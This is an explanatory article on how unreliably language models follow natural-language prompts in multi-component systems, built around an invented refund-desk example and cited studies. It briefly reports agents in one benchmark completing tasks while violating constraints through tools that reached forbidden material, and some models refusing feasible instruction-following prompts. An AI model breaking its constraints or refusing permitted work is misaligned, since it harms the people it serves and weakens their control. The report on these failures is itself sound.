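# The limits of natural-language prompting for controlling multi-component language-model systems

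## Systems built from several language-model components

A multi-component language-model system is software in which several calls to a language model, together with tools and ordinary code, each do one part of a larger task. One call might extract the facts from a customer's letter, another apply company policy to them, and a third write the answer. Builders steer these calls mainly with prompts, which are written instructions in a natural language such as English. Prompts are easy to write and quick to change, but a model follows a prompt far less reliably than a computer follows a program. A builder who has promised that the system will keep certain rules therefore needs to know how reliably the model follows its prompts.

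*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, calls systems built from several language-model components "compound AI systems" and treats "multi-agent systems", "language-model pipelines" and "language-model programs" as overlapping terms. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) sorts the parts into AI models, algorithms that supply fixed control logic, and tools such as databases or search indices. A component is any one of these parts with its own job, which can be a model call with its prompt, a tool, or a piece of ordinary code.

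### Models, prompts, tools and agents

A language model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the preceding text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.15 to "your". To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

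A prompt is the text a model starts from. A system prompt is a fixed text that the application places before the user's input, usually to set the model's role and rules. Models respond to instructions as well as they do because their developers train them further on instructions paired with suitable responses. A prompt changes only the context and the network's internal activity while it processes that context, as Jurafsky and Martin explain. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training.

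By itself, a model only produces output for other software to use. To let it act, a builder describes a tool, which is a function the application can run. The model can then emit a tool call, a structured message with the tool's name and arguments. OpenAI's guide to function calling gives issuing refunds for a lost order as one example of a tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a scheme in which the model never runs anything on its own. Ordinary code receives the request, runs the operation and returns the result as further context, so a model's request for a payment always passes through code before the payment is made.

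An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses its next action, such as a tool call. In a pipeline, the output of one component becomes the input of another. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a similar distinction between workflows, which follow predefined code paths, and agents, which direct their own process. Real systems often run an agent inside one stage of a pipeline.

*AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2022) introduced chaining, which splits a task into steps, because the models of that time handled several objectives at once badly and accumulated errors in long outputs. One chain rewrote a harsh peer review by listing the problems with a presentation, generating suggestions for each problem, and composing a friendly paragraph. In a study, 20 participants got better results with chains about 82% of the time. They also used the intermediate outputs to find out which step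 had gone wrong, which a single long prompt doesn't allow.

Models have improved greatly since then, but developers still chain calls for the same reason. Anthropic recommends chaining when a task splits cleanly into fixed subtasks, because each call is then easier, though the answer takes longer. It also advises builders to start with the simplest design and says that one well-prepared call is enough for many applications. Each added component needs its own instructions, and each link between components must be defined. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prompt chain as a specification of which prompts feed which later steps and what output format each must produce.

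### A refund desk

Consider the refund desk of an online shop. The shop is invented and all its figures are illustrative. Four components handle each letter from a customer:

- The reader extracts the order number, the purchase date and the amount.
- The checker applies the refund policy.
- The writer drafts the reply.
- The executor calls the payment tool.

In the first version of the desk, each of the four components is a model call with its own prompt. A handoff is what one component passes to the next, and here each handoff comes with the original letter.

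The shop gives refunds only within 30 days of purchase, requires a manager's approval for refunds above 200 dollars, and limits replies to customers to 120 words. These rules are requirements, which the system must follow whether or not anyone has written them in a prompt. When the builder writes a requirement into a prompt in plain language, the result is an instruction, which can differ from the requirement.

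For example, a customer's letter dated 28 March asks for a 240-dollar refund on a coffee machine bought on 3 March. The request is within the refund window because only 25 days have passed, but a manager must approve the amount. If the components work correctly, the reader gets the three facts right, the checker marks the case as needing approval, and the writer doesn't promise the refund, nor does the executor pay it, until a manager approves it.

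### What an instruction does to the output

Suppose the checker's prompt contains the instruction "Approve refunds only within 30 days of purchase", and a customer sends a letter requesting a refund for a purchase made 45 days ago. The instruction might lower the probability of the output "approve" from 60% to 2%, but the checker would still approve one such request in fifty. The letter is part of the same context as the instruction, so its account of a ruined birthday party and twelve years as a loyal customer also affects that probability.

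Compare a line of code:

`if days_since_purchase > 30: reject()`

This line always rejects the number 45, however moving the letter is and however many letters came before. The result can still be wrong if the programmer wrote the wrong condition or another component supplied the wrong number of days.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes prompt writing as programming in natural language, which it notes is far less determinate than a programming language. It advises writing prompts that are consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones. This is good advice, but a sentence of English can rule out a continuation only by making it improbable. OpenAI's prompting guide likens the developer's message to a function definition and the user's message to its arguments. The analogy is useful for organising a prompt but misleading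 about enforcement. The same guide describes model output as non-deterministic and warns that two snapshots of models from one family can give different results. Microsoft's documentation states directly that the system message "influences the model, but it doesn't guarantee compliance".

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured how a word's initial probability affects whether a model obeys an instruction not to use it. The study tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana recorded the probability of that word, then added an instruction not to use it. The model still used the word in 5% of samples where its initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. When the model always took the most probable next token, 438 of 903 prompts in the high-probability group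 still produced the forbidden word, so random sampling alone does not explain the failures. In some cases the instruction raised the word's probability.

These percentages come from a small model on a contrived task, in which the correct answer is the word the instruction forbids, so they don't carry over to a refund desk. More generally, an instruction has to overcome whatever the rest of the context inclines the model to do, and it is less likely to work when that inclination is strong.

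Instructions can also work very well. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), 48.3% of outputs explicitly mentioned a concept when the prompt mentioned it directly. When the prompt gave an instruction to suppress the concept, none did, although the texts still drifted slightly towards it in meaning. A builder who saw this result in testing would have good reason to trust the instruction for most purposes. However, finding no failures in a sample doesn't rule out a low failure rate, which would still produce some failures in a system that handles many requests.

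Prompts are also sensitive to wording in a way that code isn't. A programmer can write `days > 30` or `not (days <= 30)` and get the same behaviour. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared logically related forms of an instruction to meet an exact count, and found that one form with "avoid" scored 20.5 percentage points lower than the plain positive form. Negation can't fully explain the drop, because a second "avoid" form scored close to the positive one, while an entirely affirmative form that placed the target later scored 18.2 points lower.

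Stating a rule only in the prompt is soft enforcement, which makes violations rarer but still possible. With hard enforcement, ordinary code blocks violations whatever the model produces.

### How small failure rates compound

A small failure rate at each step can produce a large failure rate for the whole system. If each of n steps follows its instructions with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently, then all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For the refund desk's four components at 97% each, the probability that all succeed is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. On a day with 1,000 letters, about 115 would involve at least one failure. For an agent that takes twenty steps at 97% each, the probability that all succeed is 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

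In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how many steps a system can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to some level s. This number is ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the system's accuracy per step. If s is one half, a system with 97% accuracy per step can take 23 steps, and one with 99% accuracy can take 69. Two percentage points of accuracy triple the length, so a small gain on a single call can matter a great deal in a long process. Measured losses in multi-step systems are compatible with this arithmetic. For example, one agent in *Less Is More* (2026) scored 25.0%, compared with 58.3% for another design, though the experiment did not isolate compounding as the cause.

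The formula's assumptions rarely hold. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call it only a baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, because dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower, and a run can recover from an error.

The four components of the refund desk may run on the same model, and they all see the same letter, so a confusing letter is likely to make several of them fail at once. This overlap raises the share of letters with no failure. That share would range from 88% if no two components ever failed on the same letter to 97% if they always failed together. Assuming independent failures gives 88.5%, near the bottom of that range.

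When one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes, both may make the same mistake. Suppose a letter of 10 April gives the purchase date as 03/04, and the customer means 4 March. The component that reads the letter takes the date as 3 April, which puts the purchase within the 30-day limit. The checker, running on the same model and given the same letter, may well do the same. Wang and colleagues give the general rule that the chance of two checks both missing an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the cases the first has missed. If the reader gets 3% of dates wrong and the checker overlooks 3% of those, 9 wrong dates in 10,000 go undetected. If whatever misleads the reader always misleads the checker too, 300 go undetected.

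Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Such an effect makes a run go worse after its first mistake, but it does not change the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how each step goes when all earlier steps were correct.

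Repairing errors during a run makes it more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which a clean run has a 3% chance per step of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the system also has a 25% chance per step of noticing and correcting an error, about six in ten survive. Actual repair rates may be lower. In *ReflectPO* (2026), agents built on the small model Qwen3-8B later recovered from 18.74% of their erroneous steps and fully corrected 14.19% of the runs that contained errors. These rates come from one weak model, and systems designed around error correction can do far better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed such a task by cutting it into very small steps and correcting errors along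 the way.

At the refund desk, how easily an error can be fixed depends on where it occurs. Someone can shorten a 130-word draft before it goes out, and if nobody does, the customer reads ten extra words. If a payment of 900 dollars goes out without a manager's approval, the shop has to ask the customer to send the money back. The 30-day rule falls somewhere in between, since it is a simple comparison of two dates, but a model has to find one of them in a letter. The shop has to decide which of these rules it can leave to the wording of its prompts.

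## Writing down what the system must do

The checker at the refund desk has the instruction "Approve refunds only within 30 days of purchase". Suppose a customer asks on day 12 for a refund on a kettle that the shop already refunded on day 5. Approving and refusing the request both comply with the instruction. The shop wants the checker to refuse, but nobody has written that down. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification: a prompt omits an essential requirement, so several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Both behaviours here are valid only in the sense that they comply with the prompt.

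### Omission, ambiguity, conflict and rare cases

An ambiguous instruction mentions the requirement, but in words that can be read more than one way. For example, "within 30 days" doesn't settle whether a request is on time if the customer writes on day 29 and the desk opens the letter on day 31. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous text contains its competing readings, whereas an omission leaves no trace. (The paper uses "underspecified" a little more narrowly, for a clearly posed problem that lacks some fact about the case.) A builder who rereads the checker's prompt may well notice that "within 30 days" is loose, but rereading will not reveal that a rule about second refunds is missing.

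Two requirements conflict when satisfying one makes it harder to satisfy the other. The desk's limit of 120 words leaves little room for a rule that every refusal must explain its grounds and describe how to appeal. Yang and colleagues found a clear conflict in 11.4% of the pairs in their own set of requirements, meaning that stating one requirement lowered compliance with the other by more than 5 percentage points. For example, asking for code explanations that a beginner can follow lowered compliance with requirements such as describing how the code handles errors by up to 41 points. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a survey of real system prompts, found 286 files with language calling for both brevity and thoroughness, and 85 that mention both asking clarifying questions and not asking them. Many of these possible conflicts may be harmless, because a prompt can sensibly specify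 short answers by default and long ones on request.

A conditional requirement applies only to some inputs. For example, "Convert foreign currencies before applying the 200-dollar limit" matters only when a letter gives an amount in another currency. A builder can state such a requirement as easily as any other, but has to think of it first, and the letters the builder has may not include a case where it applies.

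Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, compared the effects of defects in task descriptions on 378 small Python programming tasks. With the original descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's first attempt passed the tests 79.7% of the time. The rate was 44.0% with ambiguous descriptions, 39.1% with incomplete ones and 12.9% with contradictory ones. Part of the drop comes from the method, since the tests accept only the behavior originally intended and a contradictory description may call for different behavior.

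Richter and Papadakis's more useful finding for a builder is that an incomplete prompt often produces the same wrong behaviour on every run. They ran each of three models ten times per task. Depending on the model and the defect, between 23% and 55% of the defective descriptions yielded ten programs that behaved identically and were all wrong, compared with roughly one in ten of the original descriptions. One task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude's programs returned the largest number every time, but the tests required the largest integer. If the refund desk gives the same answer to the same letter ten times, the builder has learned something about the model's consistency but still doesn't know whether the prompt is complete.

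### What models do with requirements nobody stated

Yang and colleagues tested how often a model meets a requirement that its prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). About a third came from prompts that developers had published. The rest came from gpt-4o, which the researchers asked to imagine likely failures or criticise sample outputs. Three people marked the suggestions they thought important, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked.

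Every requirement had its own validator, either a short Python script or a model following a written checking plan. A human reviewer checked 1,095 of the models' verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. Each test prompt stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered compliance with it by 22.6 points on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases, where a case is one requirement under one prompt and model, the outputs met the missing requirement at least 98% of the time. In many of the remaining cases, the outputs still complied fairly often. The models did best on format, where they reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements; many put a summary at the top without being told to. They reliably met 22.9% of unstated conditional requirements. A typical omission was a warning about the weather at the time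 of travel.

Developers' own prompts matched this pattern poorly. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts even when the test prompt omitted them, so much of what those developers wrote was redundant. Only 3 of these 21 requirements were conditional, although conditional requirements made up 40% of the full set. Three published prompts are a small sample, but the mistake is a natural one because developers think first of the ordinary case, which the model usually handles anyway.

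Default behaviour can also change between model versions. Across six versions of gpt-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20 points in an update for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One minor update made gpt-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A builder who relies on a default depends on behaviour that the model's developer never promised and may change without notice.

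Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. They followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 in the prompt the average fell to 85.0% for gpt-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. (The loss of "up to 19%" that the paper reports is Llama's.) An average requirement loses 22.6 points when it is omitted, which suggests that stating all the requirements is still slightly better than omitting them all. The comparison is rough, because the numbers come from different sets of prompts. But a builder can choose which requirements to state, and stating one that the model meets anyway only takes attention from the others.

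### Searching for the right subset

Yang and colleagues automated this choice with two optimisers, programs that try different prompts and keep the best. They started from an existing optimiser, COPRO, in which a model repeatedly proposes rewritten prompts and a second model scores the resulting outputs from 1 to 10. Their first variant, COPRO-R, replaces that score with the average pass rate on the validators for all requirements, including those absent from the prompt. The second chooses which requirements to state in the prompt. Twenty requirements allow about a million combinations, so it uses a statistical method, Bayesian optimisation, to pick each new combination based on earlier results. Each variant could try nine prompts.

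On Llama-3.3-70B, with prompts that started with 19 requirements, COPRO-R raised compliance by 5.8 points and the Bayesian version by 3.8, which average to the paper's headline gain of 4.8%. The Bayesian version also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But neither optimiser gained a full point on travel advice, and most of the Bayesian version's improvement came from product descriptions. COPRO-R's advantage over plain COPRO also shrinks at equal cost. On the only task tested this way, plain COPRO came within 0.2 points after 60 attempts, though it took 2.8 times as long.

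The optimisers themselves bring a modest improvement. Producing the list of requirements, with a reliable validator for each, takes the most work, and a builder who has that list can use it to compare prompts by hand, choose a model or test an update.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments are old. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on two more tasks, health advice and lesson planning, where models reliably met only 25.1% of unstated requirements. They report that the results held for gemini-2.5-flash, but that model is no longer current either. Studies of newer models have mostly examined one part of the problem at a time.

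This instability persists. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same conference submissions and the same reviewing prompt. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 82% of the submissions above the acceptance line, while Opus 5.5, from September, rated only 12% above it. Human reviewers put 31% above it. In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share fell by 52 points, and no paper moved up. On a separate set of papers, the two versions largely agreed about which were better, with a rank correlation of 0.73, so the update had mainly moved the threshold. The prompt gave only loose guidance on strictness: most submissions fail, and the model should neither inflate nor deflate its scores.

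Giving the models a numerical target did not fix this. When Guo replaced that guidance with an acceptance rate of about 30% and an instruction to rate accordingly, Opus 5.5 stayed at 12% and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, probably because a model reading one paper at a time cannot tell whether that paper is in the top 30%. The refund desk would have the same trouble with an instruction such as "approve about half of the claims for damaged goods", because the target applies to all the letters together and the checker sees only one at a time.

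Newer models are not reliably better at inferring what people leave unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with an unstated requirement that the model could discover by exploring the phone. For instance, a user who asks for old documents to be deleted to free up space expects files without a backup to be kept. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every criterion in 48.3% of the tasks. GPT-5 did so in 44.9%, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did so in only 20.5% and 33.7%. The researchers had discarded any task that all their frontier models passed, so the percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, and the ranking of the models is more informative.

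For a builder, the most troubling result comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*. They took 48 tasks with full instructions and made the goal, context or constraints of each either ambiguous or absent. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, then attempted every version as agents. When the goal was unclear, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73.0. This second failure is easier to miss, because the agent finishes the job while breaking the rule, whereas an agent with an unclear goal tends to stop or fail. The drop in compliance was this large partly because the researchers deliberately supplied tools that gave access to forbidden material, but the refund desk's payment tool could also be used to do something forbidden.

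Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions their agents asked would recover much of the unfinished work but leave most constraint violations in place. This makes sense, because an agent that does not know of a constraint has no reason to ask about it. When asking is part of the job, the best models do fairly well. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software commissions, each with an incomplete request and a simulated client who answers questions. After interviewing the clients, GPT-6 Astra earned 87.5% of the marks on questions about what the client wanted, and 67% of its programs passed all acceptance tests. Matters of taste are harder to draw out. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), almost no model that interviewed simulated users elicited even 1% of the unstated requirements about visual style.

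### What developers write in practice

Instruction files for coding agents show what people write down outside experiments. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects for two such files, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which coding agents read before they start work. At least one of the files appeared in 26.3% of the projects, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Among projects with instructions, the median length was 818 words, and a tenth had more than 3,010.

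Rules made up about half of the statements in an average project, and most of the others described the project or gave commands and pointers. The rules were often concrete. Among files with rules on pull requests (proposed changes to the code), 27.2% required a test plan or other evidence that the change works. Only 3.5% of the directives were vague, and more than half of the projects stated an exception to some rule. 81.8% of developers had edited their instructions after creating them, as one would expect if they add rules when they discover omissions.

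By Zarzycki's count, 74.0% of directives come without a reason, and only 10.8% of projects cite an incident or other evidence for any rule. Language models classified the statements behind these figures. In a human check, agreement was good on whether a statement was a rule (82 to 83%) but poor on its subject (43 to 50%), so the subject statistics are less reliable than the rest.

The companies that train the models moved the other way in 2026. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles it used in training with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. It argued that a model has to understand the reasons behind a rule to judge well in situations the rule does not cover. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. It removed much of the detailed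 style guidance on the grounds that more capable models need judgment where instructions do not apply. Both companies kept firm rules for some matters.

When a prompt is underspecified, giving the reason for a rule can help "where instructions run out". The rule "Do not promise a refund before approval" leaves it unclear whether the writer may say "your money should reach you soon". Adding "because the manager may refuse" settles the question. However, both companies build their documents into training, and a sentence in a prompt may not have the same effect. Zarzycki leaves open whether giving agents reasons changes what they do.

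### Is English fit for specifications?

Every remedy so far assumes that the builder will write the requirements in English. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected early to this practice in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He argued that changing an interface can increase the work on both sides, whereas enthusiasts for instructing machines in ordinary language assumed that the machine would take over some of the human's work. A formal text has to obey a few simple rules, which exclude nonsense that is "almost impossible to avoid" in a native tongue. Dijkstra therefore thought that a native tongue feels natural chiefly because it makes it easy to say things "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

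This argument is strong for ambiguity and contradiction. A programmer who compares a date with a number of days has to decide which date, and in many languages will get an error message for naming one that does not exist. The argument is much weaker for omission. A refund program that doesn't check for earlier refunds still compiles, and it pays twice. English has an advantage here that Dijkstra did not foresee, because the model may supply the missing requirement itself, as models reliably did in 41.1% of Yang's cases. But the model's guesses can change with the next version, while the program will repeat the same mistake until somebody finds it.

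In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, Morris (2024) argues that prompting began as a way for engineers to test and debug models and then became the standard way for everyone to use them. Morris considers it a poor interface that developers should phase out as quickly as possible, partly because it confuses users and because experts are building applications and research on a shaky foundation. Morris also warns against equating prompting with true natural-language interaction, so one can accept this criticism without sharing Dijkstra's general distrust of ordinary language.

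An obvious reply to both is that some requirements can't be stated formally. Yang's list for product descriptions includes a minimum of 500 characters, which one line of Python can check. But it also includes engaging and vivid language, and the list for travel advice includes a friendly, casual tone. No one can write a formal condition that separates a friendly reply from a stiff one. A list of approved phrases wouldn't work, because a reply can contain all of them and still be insulting. Even checking such a requirement takes a human or a model to read the text.

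A compromise is to keep English but give the prompt a fixed structure. *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a grammar with separate blocks for the model's role, its constraints, its variables with their data types, and the steps of its work. Before any model runs the prompt, a tool checks it for errors and can flag, for example, a step that refers to an undefined variable or one of the wrong type. Such careless mistakes are harder to spot in a plain prompt. But each constraint is still written in free English, and a model still has to follow it. The grammar also doesn't help the builder detect a missing constraint.

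Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify the requirement. The 30-day rule can be stated exactly, so a shop gains nothing by leaving it in loose English. English is the best medium available for describing courtesy, because courtesy can't be defined exactly.

### The refund desk's unstated requirements

The builder of the refund desk has three written rules and suspects that there are more. The obvious way to find them is to read some letters and replies and look for trouble. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how much reading this takes. If a requirement applies to a share *r* of the letters, the system violates it in a share *v* of those, and the reader notices a violation with probability *d*, then finding it with 95% probability takes

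N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r·v·d)

letters, assuming that the letters are independent. Take ambiguous purchase dates such as 03/04. Suppose 2% of letters contain one, the desk guesses instead of asking in 80% of these, and a reader spots half of the bad guesses. The product is 0.008, and N is 373. Second refunds are worse. A letter about the kettle and a polite approval look perfectly fine side by side, so *d* is close to zero and no amount of reading will help.

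The builder therefore also asks the shop's staff what has gone wrong before and which mistakes would be expensive. For each requirement on the resulting list, the builder writes 100 test letters to which it applies, leaves the requirement out of the prompts, and counts how often the desk meets it anyway. All the figures below are illustrative.

| Unstated requirement | Share of letters it applies to | Met without being stated | Decision |
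|---|---|---|---|
| Write courteously | 100% | 99 of 100 | Leave out |
| Answer in the customer's language | 8% | 100 of 100 | Leave out |
| Do not promise a refund that awaits approval | 10% | 88 of 100 | State, with the reason |
| Count the 30 days up to the date of the letter | 4% | 60 of 100 | Reword the existing rule |
| Ask the customer when a date has two readings | 2% | 20 of 100 | State |
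| Pass letters that mention an injury to a person | 0.5% | 45 of 100 | State |
| Add up all refunds on an order before applying the 200-dollar limit | 1% | 5 of 100 | Give to code |
| Never refund the same purchase twice | 1% | 0 of 100 | Give to code |

Frequency alone would be a poor guide to these decisions. Courtesy matters in every letter, but the desk hardly ever fails at it. Injuries come up in only one letter in 200, but a cheerful 30-dollar refund to someone with a burnt hand could harm the shop more than a month of clumsy replies. No prompt wording can meet the last two requirements, because they depend on earlier payments, which the letter does not reliably mention. Some component has to look up those payments, and ordinary code should then compare the amounts.

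The builder leaves two requirements out of the prompts but keeps them on the list with their test letters, because the next model update may change the defaults and the builder will want to run the letters again.

The remaining conflict is between the 120-word limit and the staff's wish for every refusal to explain its grounds and describe how to appeal. In trial runs, including both pushes a quarter of the refusals past the limit. It is better for the shop to resolve this than for the prompt to state both rules, because the writer would then break one rule in some letters and the other in others. The shop keeps the limit and the explanation but replaces the description of the appeal with a link, and the builder writes this into the prompt as a single instruction.

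## Putting many instructions into one prompt

The refund desk writer's prompt now contains eight instructions. Every reply must stay within 120 words, open with the decision, quote the order number, name the rule behind the decision, link to the help page and close with the shop's name. It must not promise a refund that is still awaiting approval or mention the shop's internal notes. A good model can follow any one of these instructions almost every time, but the shop needs replies that follow all eight.

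The per-instruction rate is the share of individual instructions that the writer follows. The all-instructions rate is the share of replies in which it follows every instruction. Small failure rates compound here as they do across the desk's components. If the writer follows each of eight instructions 95% of the time and failures are independent, it follows all eight in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of replies. At 99% per instruction, the figure rises to 92%. The all-instructions rate is higher when violations are concentrated in the same few replies.

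Some instructions are much harder to follow than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o obeyed a ban on commas every time, but wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time. A model can't follow all its instructions more often than it follows the hardest one. Suppose the writer follows seven instructions 99% of the time each and the word limit 80% of the time. If failures are independent, it follows all eight in 75% of replies. Raising one of the seven to 100% would add less than a percentage point, whereas raising the word limit to 99% would add almost 18. A builder should therefore measure each instruction separately before rewriting the whole prompt.

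### How fast compliance falls

The most detailed measurements come from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested 15 models on short writing tasks with one to twelve instructions each, drawn from 36 types. For example, one prompt asked for an essay on renewable energy with three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight characters, and the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". One program removed combinations of instructions that no text could satisfy, and another checked whether the models followed each instruction.

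The average per-instruction rate fell smoothly as the number of instructions, k, grew:

per-instruction rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

Each added instruction cut the rate at which models followed individual instructions to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight instructions, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The share of outputs that followed every instruction fell much faster, losing roughly 31% of its value with each added instruction. With eight instructions in the prompt, models followed 41% of individual instructions but followed all eight in 5.7% of outputs.

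For each model, Vasileva also reports the smallest number of instructions at which the all-instructions rate fell below 50%:

| Number of instructions | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | GPT-5.5 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 3 235B, Grok 4.1 |
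| 1 | Kimi K2.6 |

Some of these thresholds partly reflect the test's set-up. Models had to put their final answer between two tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the scoring program graded everything the model had written, including its reasoning, and often failed it on every criterion. The output limit also affected rankings, with Claude Opus 4.7 placing tenth at 4,096 tokens and second at 16,384.

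Models followed all eight instructions 5.7% of the time, far above the 0.08% expected if each instruction had an independent 41% chance of success. Part of the gap arises because 41% is an average over very different models. GPT-5.5 followed 80% of the instructions at this level and DeepSeek V4 Pro 12%. Raising each model's own rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, nearly all of it from the two or three best models. Prompts also differ in difficulty. Overall, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but met an exact word count no more than 15% of the time, so a prompt with eight easy instructions has a fair chance of complete success, while including an exact word count makes it unlikely. Failures also cluster because a refusal can break many instructions at once, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible prompts that they failed.

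Apart from such cases, Vasileva found that instructions failed nearly independently. Across 601 pairs of instructions, the average correlation between failures was 0.067, where 0 means that the two fail independently and 1 means that they always fail together. The few high values, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every instruction that depends on the sentence count.

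Adding instructions most reduced compliance with those that a model has to keep track of while it writes. Instructions about structure, such as sentence and paragraph counts, lost twice as much of their initial compliance rate per added instruction as instructions about particular words or letters. Near misses were common. When told never to repeat a word, models averaged 78.6% for partial compliance but complied fully only 28.4% of the time. At the refund desk, the word limit also has to be tracked throughout the reply. Quoting the order number takes one action, so compliance with that instruction should fall less as others are added.

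These rates are much too pessimistic for ordinary prompts, which rarely ask for anything as hard as an essay without the letter "e". With easier instructions, the share of outputs that follow every instruction still collapses, but it takes more instructions to get there. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, which used more natural requirements, GPT-4o still met 85.0% of them when its prompt contained 19. If failures were independent, only about 5% of outputs would meet all 19.

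### Plans, corrections and retries

Vasileva tested three remedies on three models each. The first told the model to plan before writing. This barely changed the rate of decline compared with a prompt of the same length without the advice, and GPT-5.5's threshold fell by one instruction. Allowing more room for output raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three instructions to five without any planning. A builder who sees instructions dropped should first check whether the model is running out of tokens.

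The second remedy was to ask the model to check and revise its own output. The all-instructions rate rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but not at all for Claude Opus 4.7.

The third remedy was to generate five answers and count the prompt as passed if any of them followed every instruction. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵, which turns a 20% chance into 67%. The largest measured gains were 22 to 24 percentage points, while this formula predicted 51 to 54. The five answers almost always differed in wording, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. An application would gain even less, because it needs a verifier to find the one good answer among the five.

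Correction and retries raised the thresholds by only one or two instructions. That helps if the writer needs to follow eight instructions and reliably follows seven, but it isn't enough for a prompt with thirty.

### Instructions that rule each other out

The instructions in a real prompt may conflict, so Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew instructions at random and kept every combination, compatible or not. They used a pool of 22 instructions that a program could check, such as "use at most 50 words", "write in lowercase" and "output valid JSON" (a data format that programs can read). They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini on prompts containing one to twenty of these instructions.

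When given one instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With five, they each followed between 82% and 85% of the instructions. With twenty, Sonnet followed 60%, Gemini 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. However, the ranking depended on the task, and GPT-5-mini did as well as Sonnet at writing code.

Much of this fall was unavoidable. Fifteen pairs of instructions in the pool can't both be followed, and nine of these involve JSON, because a JSON object can't also begin with "Answer:" or contain the headings and bullet points that other instructions demand. In one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which broke all four of the instructions it failed. A prompt with twenty instructions leaves out only two of the 22, so it always contains at least one contradictory pair. By a simple count, a perfect model could follow about 82% of the instructions in such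 a prompt on average, compared with about 55% for a model that always outputs JSON.

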